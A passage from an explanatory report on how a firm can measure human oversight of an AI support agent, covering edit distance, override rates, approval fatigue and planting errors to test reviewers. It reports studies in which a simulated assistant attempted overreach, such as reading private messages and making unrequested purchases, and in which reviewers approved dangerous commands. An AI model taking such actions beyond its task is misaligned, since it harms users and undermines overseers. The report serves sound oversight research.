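Separating the last two labels is useful because the firm can change the agent's instructions if reviewers keep fixing the tone, but personal preferences will vary with whoever is on shift.

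The labels should apply to individual changes, since one edited draft may contain several. Sharma and colleagues sorted the changes made by doctors in their study in a similar way and counted 63 deletions of redundant details, 43 additions of missing or local information, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 rewordings. Deleting whole sentences adds a lot to edit distance, so in a set of edits like this the distance would mostly reflect how wordy the drafts were.

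A label doesn't show how serious the problem was. A draft that gets the colour of a jumper slightly wrong needs a factual correction but will rarely hurt anyone, while one that leaves out a deadline could cost the customer a refund. The person assigning the labels should therefore also record whether each change corrected a material error. Edits that made the draft worse are also worth recording. Sharma and colleagues found grammar mistakes, punctuation errors or informal phrasing in nine of the answers that doctors had edited directly.

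The reviewer knows best why they made a change, and the software can ask them for a reason when they send the message. Sharma and colleagues suggest requiring such reasons as one way to keep doctors from relying too much on drafts. But a busy reviewer may pick the first reason listed, and a manager who wants to promote the agent has an incentive to label corrections as personal preference. The final label should come from someone who knows the firm's policies and has no stake in the promotion, such as a quality specialist from another team. A second person should independently label a sample so the firm can see how much the labels depend on who assigns them.

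Judgments of a draft may depend quite a lot on who makes them. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) had two physicians at Ohio State assess the strengths and faults of 201 drafts by GPT-3.5. The physicians worked out the categories together on about half the drafts, then judged the rest separately. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, which a firm could also do.

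The physicians disagreed much more about editing. Of the drafts for general messages that each was willing to use, one thought 26% needed major edits and the other thought 65% did. If the two had worked on the same support team, the average edit distance would have depended heavily on which of them handled more messages.

Lee and colleagues' results also support giving missing information its own label. The physicians found fault with the information in 56 of the drafts for general messages. In 34 cases, at least one physician thought the draft failed to address what the patient wanted to know, and in 11, at least one thought it was wrong.

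A language model could do a first sort of the edits. EditJudge's matching model gave the same labels as humans on 96% of a small test set, but that task was only to identify whether two passages had the same content. Judging whether a change mattered is harder, so someone should check the model's labels against human ones before relying on them.

### How the draft changes what the reviewer writes

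Even perfect labels cover only the changes that reviewers made. People who start from a given number or text tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who starts from a draft will often send something closer to it than what they would have written alone. Edit distance then understates how far the draft was from the reviewer's own answer, even if the reviewer read every word. (Unread drafts, which have an edit distance of zero, are a separate problem.)

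One of the ophthalmologists described leaving a draft's advice unchanged although he disagreed with it. The draft told patients that they could wash their hair one week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he kept the advice because it was "not completely wrong", so its edit distance was zero.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, tested anchoring more systematically. (This is not the Chen whose team built Stanford's error checker.) Six radiation oncologists first answered simulated messages from cancer patients on their own, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were clinically acceptable. Their own replies averaged 34 words and the drafts 169, so turning a draft into the physician's own reply would have taken at least 135 word edits on average. Their edited replies averaged 160 words, only nine fewer than the drafts.

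The drafts also changed the substance of the physicians' replies. Chen and colleagues checked the replies for ten kinds of content, such as telling the patient to come in urgently. The edited replies did not differ detectably from the drafts in their mix of content, but they differed clearly from what the physicians had written alone. The drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to offer education and advice on self-care, which makes their influence worrying. Two physicians assessed some of the 100 drafts, giving 156 assessments in all. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 assessments and a risk of death in one, usually because the draft misjudged or miscommunicated how urgent the problem was.

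Agreement between the physicians about what to tell patients rose from a kappa of 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited drafts. Chen and colleagues suggest that physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to phrase their own. That is plausible, but some of the agreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind, because physicians who left the same passage unedited gave the same advice. The physicians also had instructions to make the drafts acceptable, which is a lower standard than matching what they would have written themselves.

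There are signs of the same anchoring in live use. The San Diego researchers randomly assigned 52 physicians to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and also followed 70 colleagues who received no drafts. They estimate that access to drafts made replies 17.9% longer. By default, the software added a line saying that it had generated part of the message, which may account for some of the extra length. In Groningen, the median ROUGE-1 overlap between draft and reply was 86% when physicians kept a meaningful part of the draft, compared with 16% when they started from a blank page. But they chose which drafts to use, presumably the ones they already agreed with, so anchoring can't account for the whole gap.

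A draft's influence on the writer can also improve a reply. In the cataract study, answers written from scratch averaged 90 characters, while those from doctors who edited a draft and cut it down still averaged 264. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated answers from the direct-editing condition as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The ophthalmologist's two weeks may have been better advice than the draft's one week, or just a local habit. Neither edit distance nor the distance from what he would have written alone can show which.

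A firm can at least measure how much seeing a draft influences the reply. *Poetic or Prosaic?*, a preprint on 30 primary care physicians who received drafts between September 2023 and August 2024, has a suitable design. During a baseline period, the software wrote drafts but did not show them to the physicians, so comparing those drafts with the physicians' replies shows how much the two differed when the physicians wrote unaided.

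The retailer could do the same by hiding the drafts for a random sample of messages. If the average edit distance was 70% for hidden drafts and 15% for visible ones, seeing the draft would account for the 55-point gap. Much of that gap would come from harmless differences in wording that reviewers accepted when they saw the draft. To find the rest, someone would have to compare the hidden drafts with what staff wrote and sort the differences using the same five labels.

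## Override rate: how often people overrule the agent, and who was right

Support messages often contain a decision, and the override rate counts only changes to that decision. Suppose a customer returns a jacket two days after the deadline and the retailer's agent drafts a refusal. If the reviewer grants the refund, she has overridden the agent, but if she keeps the refusal and adds an apology, she has only edited the draft.

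Edit distance can't identify overrides, since changing "cannot" to "can" reverses a refusal by deleting three characters. Counting discarded drafts doesn't work well either, because a reviewer may discard a draft and give the same answer in her own words. The software therefore has to record the decision separately from the text, for instance in a field that reads "refund: no".

### What silence means

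Aviation researchers distinguish management by consent, where the automation can't act until a person agrees, from management by exception, where it can act on its own unless a person stops it. Drafting is management by consent, since an unopened draft never goes out. Letting the agent's refund decisions take effect after 30 minutes unless somebody stops them would be management by exception.

Management by consent requires at least a click for every acceptance, while management by exception records an acceptance whenever nobody acts, whether staff agreed with the decision, noticed it too late or were away. Suppose that, under management by exception, the agent makes 1,000 refund decisions, and staff open 300 of them and stop 15. The override rate is 1.5% of all decisions but 5% of those that staff opened, and the 700 decisions nobody opened are not evidence of agreement.

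People can also click approve without checking the draft. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest.

Most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. They leaned towards management by exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or thought the task less critical. A busy support queue often meets all three conditions, and it also gives staff the least time to notice a bad decision. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied proposals for air traffic controllers to manage by exception.

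*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for developers, puts sending an email in a tier where the agent goes ahead, notifies the user and lets them undo the action. The user can undo an email only if the software delays sending it. The guide also suggests that developers consider promoting any type of action that users always approve. If developers count every action that nobody undid as approved, they would also be counting actions that nobody noticed.

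### Four outcomes and one rate

Even when a person decides every case, the override rate leaves out who was right. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent was right** | Correct decision stands | Correct decision overruled |
| **Agent was wrong** | Error passes | Error caught |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. The override rate counts every rejection, correct or not, so it mixes caught errors with under-reliance and leaves out over-reliance.

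Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of those errors that reviewers catch) and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers overrule. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The firm knows the left-hand side and none of the three quantities on the right, so very different situations can produce the same rate. In each of these invented cases, reviewers override 50 of 1,000 decisions on whether to grant a refund:

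| Case | Errors caught | Correct decisions overruled | Errors passed | Wrong outcomes with review | Wrong outcomes without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Mistaken reviewers | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Faultless agent | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Poor agent, hasty reviewers | 50 | 0 | 350 | 350 | 400 |

A promotion rule that caps the override rate at 5% would treat all four cases alike. But promoting the faultless agent would prevent 50 wrong outcomes, while promoting the poor one would add 50 to the 350 that customers already get.

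When the choice is yes or no and all mistakes are equally serious, review helps only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, so more than half of their overrides have to be right. A firm can check this by judging the overrides alone. It still wouldn't know how many errors the reviewers missed, because all 50 overrides are right with both the careful reviewers and the hasty ones.

An agent can also improve without much change in its override rate. In an experiment reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions adopted 77.0% of the right ones and 61.0% of the wrong ones, so they rejected 23% and 39%. If the retailer's reviewers behaved the same way, an agent that improved from 80% to 95% correct would lower the override rate only from about 26% to 24%.

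These figures come from 122 questions on which the model had low confidence, so people may be better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones on ordinary questions. But even when people rejected a wrong suggestion, their own answer was right only 28.9% of the time. A reviewer at the retailer could likewise replace one wrong refund amount with another.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who checked court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes but relied on some. They gained more accuracy by following its correct advice than they lost by following its errors.

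A low override rate may also reflect how the firm treats its staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for meaningful oversight. Two of them are that reviewers know they may override the agent and that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers where managers measure throughput. If the retailer ranks staff by tickets closed per hour, and an override takes three minutes while an approval takes ten seconds, reviewers have a reason to approve decisions they doubt.

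### How hospitals judge overrides

Hospitals have studied overrides for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the ordering software may warn that it interacts with another medicine, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint without peer review, covers 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. It estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

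*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an older, peer-reviewed review of 23 studies, covers more kinds of alert. It found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%, and expert judges considered between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The clearest contrast is in one of the outpatient studies, where clinicians overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones were. Judged by override rates alone, the two kinds of alert would have seemed equally useless.

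Inappropriate overrides also did harm. Poly and colleagues report that adverse drug events increased after such overrides in all five of the studies that looked at these events.

Researchers usually judge an override by writing criteria for each type of alert from published guidelines and then checking the patient's record. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, a researcher collected the relevant facts for 300 overrides and an attending physician reviewed each case. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers knew that some prescribers overrode alerts often, but not how often any individual did. Their agreement was excellent (kappa 0.93).

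The result also depends on which overrides are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 338 of 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts (68.2%) were appropriate. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, so the figure may not hold for other providers.

Most of this research judges only the overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, also judged the alerts that physicians followed, so they could count how often physicians were right or wrong to follow an alert as well as to override one. Of the 382 alerts they studied in a Seoul emergency department, only 28 were clinically appropriate. Physicians followed 13 of those and overrode 15. They rightly overrode 340 of the 354 inappropriate alerts and wrongly followed 8,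 and the study's panel couldn't judge the response to the other 6.

Although 96% of the overrides were justified, the physicians ignored more than half of the alerts that mattered. A study of the overrides alone would have missed the second figure.

The Seoul percentages don't describe the whole system, because Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode. The judges agreed only moderately about the alerts (a kappa of 0.47) and even less about the responses (0.28). The software had no prompt for physicians to explain an override, which probably made judging harder.

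The study also showed that logs can miss overrides. An earlier study by the same team, based on log data alone, found an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% after the chart review. Physicians often removed a prescription after an alert and then ordered the same thing again within 48 hours. This implies that at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as heeded were really overrides. The choice of alerts and a new alert database may explain part of the gap. At the retailer, a reviewer might approve the agent's refusal of a refund on Monday, and a colleague might grant the refund on Tuesday after the customer complains. The firm should check for such reversals before it counts Monday's decision as accepted.

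### What carries over to drafts

An alert warns a doctor about something they have already decided to do. If a doctor using Seoul's software doesn't notice the alert, the prescription goes ahead unchanged, which counts as an override. A draft proposes what to do next, so a reviewer who clicks send without thinking has accepted it. Fatigue should therefore raise override rates for alerts and lower them for drafts, which means the 80% figure can't be used to predict what support staff will do.

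A firm can borrow the practice of judging each override. The retailer could have two people who know its policies judge all 50 overrides against written criteria, without telling them which reviewer made which decision. They should see only what the reviewer could have known at the time, since a refund that looked reasonable on Monday may look foolish after the customer's fraud is discovered on Friday. The firm also needs to judge some accepted decisions, though it would need additional methods to estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

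Hospitals often don't check whether overrides were appropriate. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. They propose tracking the share of responses that are appropriate and treating a sustained fall below an established baseline as a sign of alert fatigue, but they haven't tested this yet. In the four invented refund cases, that share would be 100% for the careful reviewers, 90% for the mistaken ones, 95% with the faultless agent and 65% with the poor one, although the override rate is 5% in all four.

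### An experiment where the right answer was known

An experimenter can avoid the slow work of judging real decisions by settling in advance which actions the agent should take. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervise a simulated personal assistant through a scripted day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

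In the ordinary approval condition, 34 participants had to allow or deny every action. They approved 40% of the overreach:

| | Allowed | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Task required the action** | 352 | 22 |
| **Action was overreach** | 96 | 142 |

The override rate here was 27%, and 87% of the denials were right. Participants still let through two in five of the actions they should have stopped, so those two figures are not enough to show attentive supervision.

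"Should have stopped" means that the action went beyond the assigned task, not necessarily that it was unwanted. In this group, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have found the call helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%.

Yan compared this arrangement with two others. In the first, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant, who approved 46% of the overreach. In the second, participants first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, the rule-writing group blocked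 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed every action.

Yan doesn't claim that writing rules makes people careless. Rule-writers saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so the 67% leaves out everything they had already forbidden or allowed. The comparison of approval rates was also exploratory. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the experiment can compare them as wholes but can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Some rule-writers were recruited later, without random assignment, although the gap in blocked overreach was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants from the initial randomised round.

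Nobody in the study risked real money or private data, and the session took about 11 minutes. Support staff who are accountable for their decisions might be more careful, or they might become less careful as they tire over a full shift.

The 40% also combines actions with very different rates. Participants in the ordinary approval condition allowed the airport call 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. The overall override rate, like the acceptance rate, depends on the mix of messages, so a firm should calculate a separate rate for each kind of decision.

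## Approving drafts without reading them

When a reviewer approves a draft unchanged, the software logs an acceptance, an edit distance of zero and no override, whether she read it carefully or not at all. The argument for promotion relies on reviewers stopping bad drafts, so how often they approve drafts without checking them matters a great deal.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system's work less as the system comes to seem reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, which is normal on a support desk. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias is the related tendency to follow a decision aid instead of looking at the evidence. The review found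 that it affected teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. A firm therefore can't assume that telling reviewers to be careful or adding a second reviewer will solve the problem.

Approval fatigue comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. (Claude Code is a coding agent that, in its manual mode, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files.) Even a reviewer who distrusts the agent may be tired by the 80th draft. Reviewers may also skim the first draft of the day, when they are well rested, because last week's drafts were fine. Both problems will probably occur when a good agent gives a reviewer many drafts to approve.

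In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular AI users about times when they accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started paying attention again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Draft reviewers learn about the agent's mistakes mainly by catching them. Once a reviewer stops reading the drafts, she finds no more mistakes, and the agent seems more reliable than ever. A customer's complaint could correct her impression, but it may arrive days later and go to a colleague.

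### How inattention changes the figures

The retailer's reviewers opened 1,900 drafts in four weeks, and this example assumes they read all of them. In December they are busier, so they read only half of the drafts they open and approve the rest unread. The agent and the mix of messages haven't changed.

| | Reviewers read every draft they open | Reviewers read half |
|---|---|---|
| Approved unread | 0 | 950 |
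| Read and sent unchanged | 1,200 | 600 |
| Read, edited and sent | 500 | 250 |
| Read and discarded | 200 | 100 |
| Unchanged-send rate (share of opened drafts) | 63% | 82% |
| Material errors corrected | 20 | 10 |

The unchanged-send rate now passes a promotion threshold of 80%. Total editing halves, and because more drafts go out, the average edit distance per sent draft falls by slightly more than half. Reviewers also correct half as many material errors. These figures all changed for the same reason, so they don't confirm one another, though a manager who sees them improve together may think they do.

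The same thing happens with any starting figures. Leave discarded drafts aside, and let r be the share of drafts that reviewers read, u the share of those that they send unchanged, and d the average edit distance of the drafts they read. Then:

unchanged-send rate = (1 − r) + r × u

average edit distance = r × d

When reviewers read a smaller share of drafts, the unchanged-send rate rises and the average edit distance falls, even if the drafts are no better. Suppose reviewers who read every draft send 60% unchanged, and the average edit distance is 20%. If they read only half and send the rest unchanged, the figures become 80% and 10%. Better drafts could produce the same figures even if reviewers still read every one, so the manager can't tell from these two measures which happened.

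### Physicians who missed errors in drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether physicians correct faulty drafts before sending them. The study was a cross-sectional simulation with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

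Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each one. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed.

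Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At least another 20% edited the draft but still sent the error. So at the retailer, the 500 edited drafts may contain undetected errors, as may the 1,200 sent unchanged. A reviewer who rewrote the greeting read at least the first line, but may not have checked the refund amount.

In a survey after the task, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. A firm that asks its reviewers whether the agent is ready could get a similarly favourable answer from people who have missed most of its errors.

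Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have missed errors partly out of complacency, since most of the drafts had none. That is plausible, but some physicians may have lacked the knowledge to spot an error. A physician who didn't know the vaccination guidance had changed would have approved the outdated advice however carefully she read it.

The study was also small, and the patients were fictitious. Of the drafts, 22% were faulty, probably far more than a firm would see from an agent it was considering letting send messages on its own. If people check less when errors are rare, they might miss an even larger share in a real queue. On the other hand, the physicians were asked to work from the drafts, whereas clinicians in the live pilots covered by Guo and colleagues used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

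### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. As they worked, they received prompts to approve commands. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

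Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each action) replaces the human approver. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. A checker that examined every command could therefore recognise most of them as dangerous.

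Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can also explain only a small part of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

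The 13.6% is a poor estimate of any support team's catch rate. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing they approved could do harm. They were also judging commands instead of messages. A customer reply is easier to read than a command, but a wrong refund amount looks less alarming than an instruction to delete files, so errors in replies could be easier or harder to catch. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many customers, along with a comparison of real sessions that also favoured auto mode.

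The participants in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action did much better, denying 60% of the actions that went beyond their assistant's task. But seven of the 18 actions did so, and participants were therefore regularly reminded that the assistant needed watching. A reviewer who sees one faulty draft in a hundred gets very few such reminders, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the rarity of errors explains the gap in results.

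### Checking and still missing the error

Reviewers can also miss errors when they make some effort to check. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke one requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

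Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident about the solutions they got wrong as about those they got right, so a firm would learn little by asking reviewers to tick a box saying they are sure.

Some participants ran generic tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misinterpreted it. People who rated themselves as advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A support reviewer who often uses the agent but doesn't know the returns policy may likewise approve a draft that misstates it.

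Each participant also had two tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed the checks. When a silent defect came right after one of these failures, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If draft reviewers behave the same way, a glaring mistake may make them careful only briefly.

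### When approving without checking makes sense

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people also approve most permission prompts. Anthropic reports an approval rate of 97%, compared with 93% in its earlier post, and takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to push back. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for a change.

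The 97% approval rate can't show that users are careless, because most prompts may deserve approval. Anthropic concedes that most are probably for safe, routine commands. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve the other 99%. When Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Users who reject 3% of prompts could even be stricter than they need to be, though the comparison is rough because some of those actions would never have triggered a prompt.

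Sometimes a reviewer is right not to check at all. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a simple model of when. Let q be the probability that a draft contains an error, k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to fix it, and c the minutes it costs somebody if the error goes out. If a reviewer spends V minutes checking, the chance of finding an error that is there is 1 − e^(−V/k). The expected cost of handling the draft is then:

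V + q × (chance of finding the error × R + chance of missing it × c)

The reviewer finds fewer errors with each extra minute of checking. The loss is lowest when she checks for k × ln(q/q₀) minutes, where q is the error rate and q₀ = k/(c − R). If q is below q₀, the loss is lowest when she doesn't check.

For example, if finding an error at the retailer takes one minute on average, fixing it takes two, and sending it is as bad as losing 62 minutes, then q₀ is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the agent makes errors in 5% of drafts, a reviewer should spend about 1.1 minutes on each draft, which would catch two thirds of the errors. If it makes errors in 1% of drafts, she should approve everything unread. She would correct nothing, and a manager would be right to conclude that review was no longer worth the time.

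However, the reviewer acts on the error rate she believes in. If she thinks the rate is 1% when it is really 5%, she still approves everything unread, and the manager would be wrong to draw the same conclusion. She may also count only her own time. If an error takes up 62 minutes in total but only 11 of hers, her own break-even error rate is 1/9, or 11%. It then makes sense for her to skip checks that the firm would want her to do.

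Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs, each containing nine figures. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model, so it shows that this effect is possible but not that people behave this way.

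Evidence from real reviewers is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. Approvals of code written by people showed no such trend over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

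That could be complacency, but Yu and colleagues can't rule out that the agents' code improved, and they have no data on defects found after approval. The reviewers' comments didn't decline significantly on four common measures, including vocabulary and technical detail. About 28% of the reviewers became less approving over time. Most reviews still didn't end in approval, so any complacency was mild.

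Experienced users may also switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupt them more often. This kind of checking can work for a long coding task. It is much less useful for email, where the first visible sign of trouble may be a message that has already been sent.

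For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from AI agents. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A firm would be making the same mistake if it let an agent send a kind of message on its own just because reviewers always approved the drafts.

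### Three teams with the same agent

The effect on a promotion decision is easiest to see when the number of errors is known, as in this invented example. Three teams each review the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of which contain a material error. Team A is attentive and catches 80% of the errors. Team B catches a third, like the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, and Team C catches 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers. The correction rate is the share of all drafts in which reviewers corrected a material error.

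| Team | Catch rate | Errors corrected | Correction rate | Errors sent to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40 | 4.0% | 10 |
| B | One third | 17 | 1.7% | 33 |
| C | 13.6% | 7 | 0.7% | 43 |

The agent's correction rate is lowest when the least attentive team reviews its drafts. If the firm lets the agent send messages on its own once the rate is below 2%, the agent fails with Team A and passes with the other two. For Team C to report the same 4% correction rate as Team A, the agent would have to make about 294 errors in 1,000 drafts.

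Reviewers' attention can also change while the agent's error rate stays the same. If a team's catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, as it did between early and late prompts in Anthropic's study, the correction rate would fall from 0.85% to 0.25%. On a manager's chart, the agent would seem to have stopped making most of its errors.

If the firm let the agent send these messages on its own, Team A's customers would receive 50 errors instead of 10, and Team C's would receive 50 instead of 43. Removing review would do little extra harm to Team C's customers because Team C's reviewers catch only 7 of the 50 errors. If they became as attentive as Team A's, their customers would receive 33 fewer errors than they do now.

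The manager can't detect this from the 0.7% figure, because fully attentive reviewers would report the same figure for an agent that made only seven errors. To tell the two situations apart, the firm needs to estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, for example by planting errors in drafts.

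## Estimating the errors reviewers miss

The retailer's logs can't show how many material errors reviewers missed beyond the 20 they corrected, but timing data can suggest which approvals to distrust. To estimate that number, the retailer has to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, or have two people check the same drafts separately.

### What the logs suggest

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 200-word draft takes 50 seconds to read. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on every draft, whether it has 40 words or 300, probably isn't reading the long ones through. But she may not need to if she has answered the same returns question a hundred times, because she can go straight to the refund amount and compare it with the order. She might catch more errors than a new colleague who reads every word.

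Comparing reviewers with their own past behavior helps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't rise when the work gets more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers look for more information when the stakes rise. In customer support this may be the most useful signal, because a reviewer who never opened the order can't have checked the refund against it unless she already knew the amount.

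Review time has to be measured from when the reviewer opens the draft. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 400 GitHub reviewers as *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. The median time between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours in the early reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. The code was probably just waiting longer in a queue, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers were taking more care.

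Over the same reviews, approvals rose and comments per review fell by 22%. Yu and colleagues think this fits reflexive approval better than well-founded trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code just as closely. But reviewers tend to comment on faults, so better code would also attract fewer comments.

They recommend a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. But long runs are normal with a good agent. If reviewers send 80% of drafts unchanged, about one in nine sequences of ten drafts will contain no edits by chance. A run is more suspicious if it is fast, for example if a reviewer opens and sends ten 100-word drafts within a minute.

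Comparing how many errors reviewers correct can show that some are missing errors, if the reviewers get similar drafts. Suppose the retailer assigns drafts at random, and Ana and Ben each review 400. Ana corrects eight material errors and Ben corrects one. Ben probably missed most of the errors that Ana would have caught. Without random assignment, Ana might have corrected more errors because she handled more refund disputes. And if Ana were as inattentive as Ben, their figures would match, and the comparison wouldn't show that either was missing errors.

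These signals also get less reliable once staff know that managers track them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a reviewer who has to spend 30 seconds on each draft can leave it open while she answers a colleague.

### Planting errors

A firm can measure the catch rate directly by deliberately putting faulty drafts into the review queue and counting how many of them reviewers correct. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, but say they know of no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' activity at the companies developing the most advanced AI.

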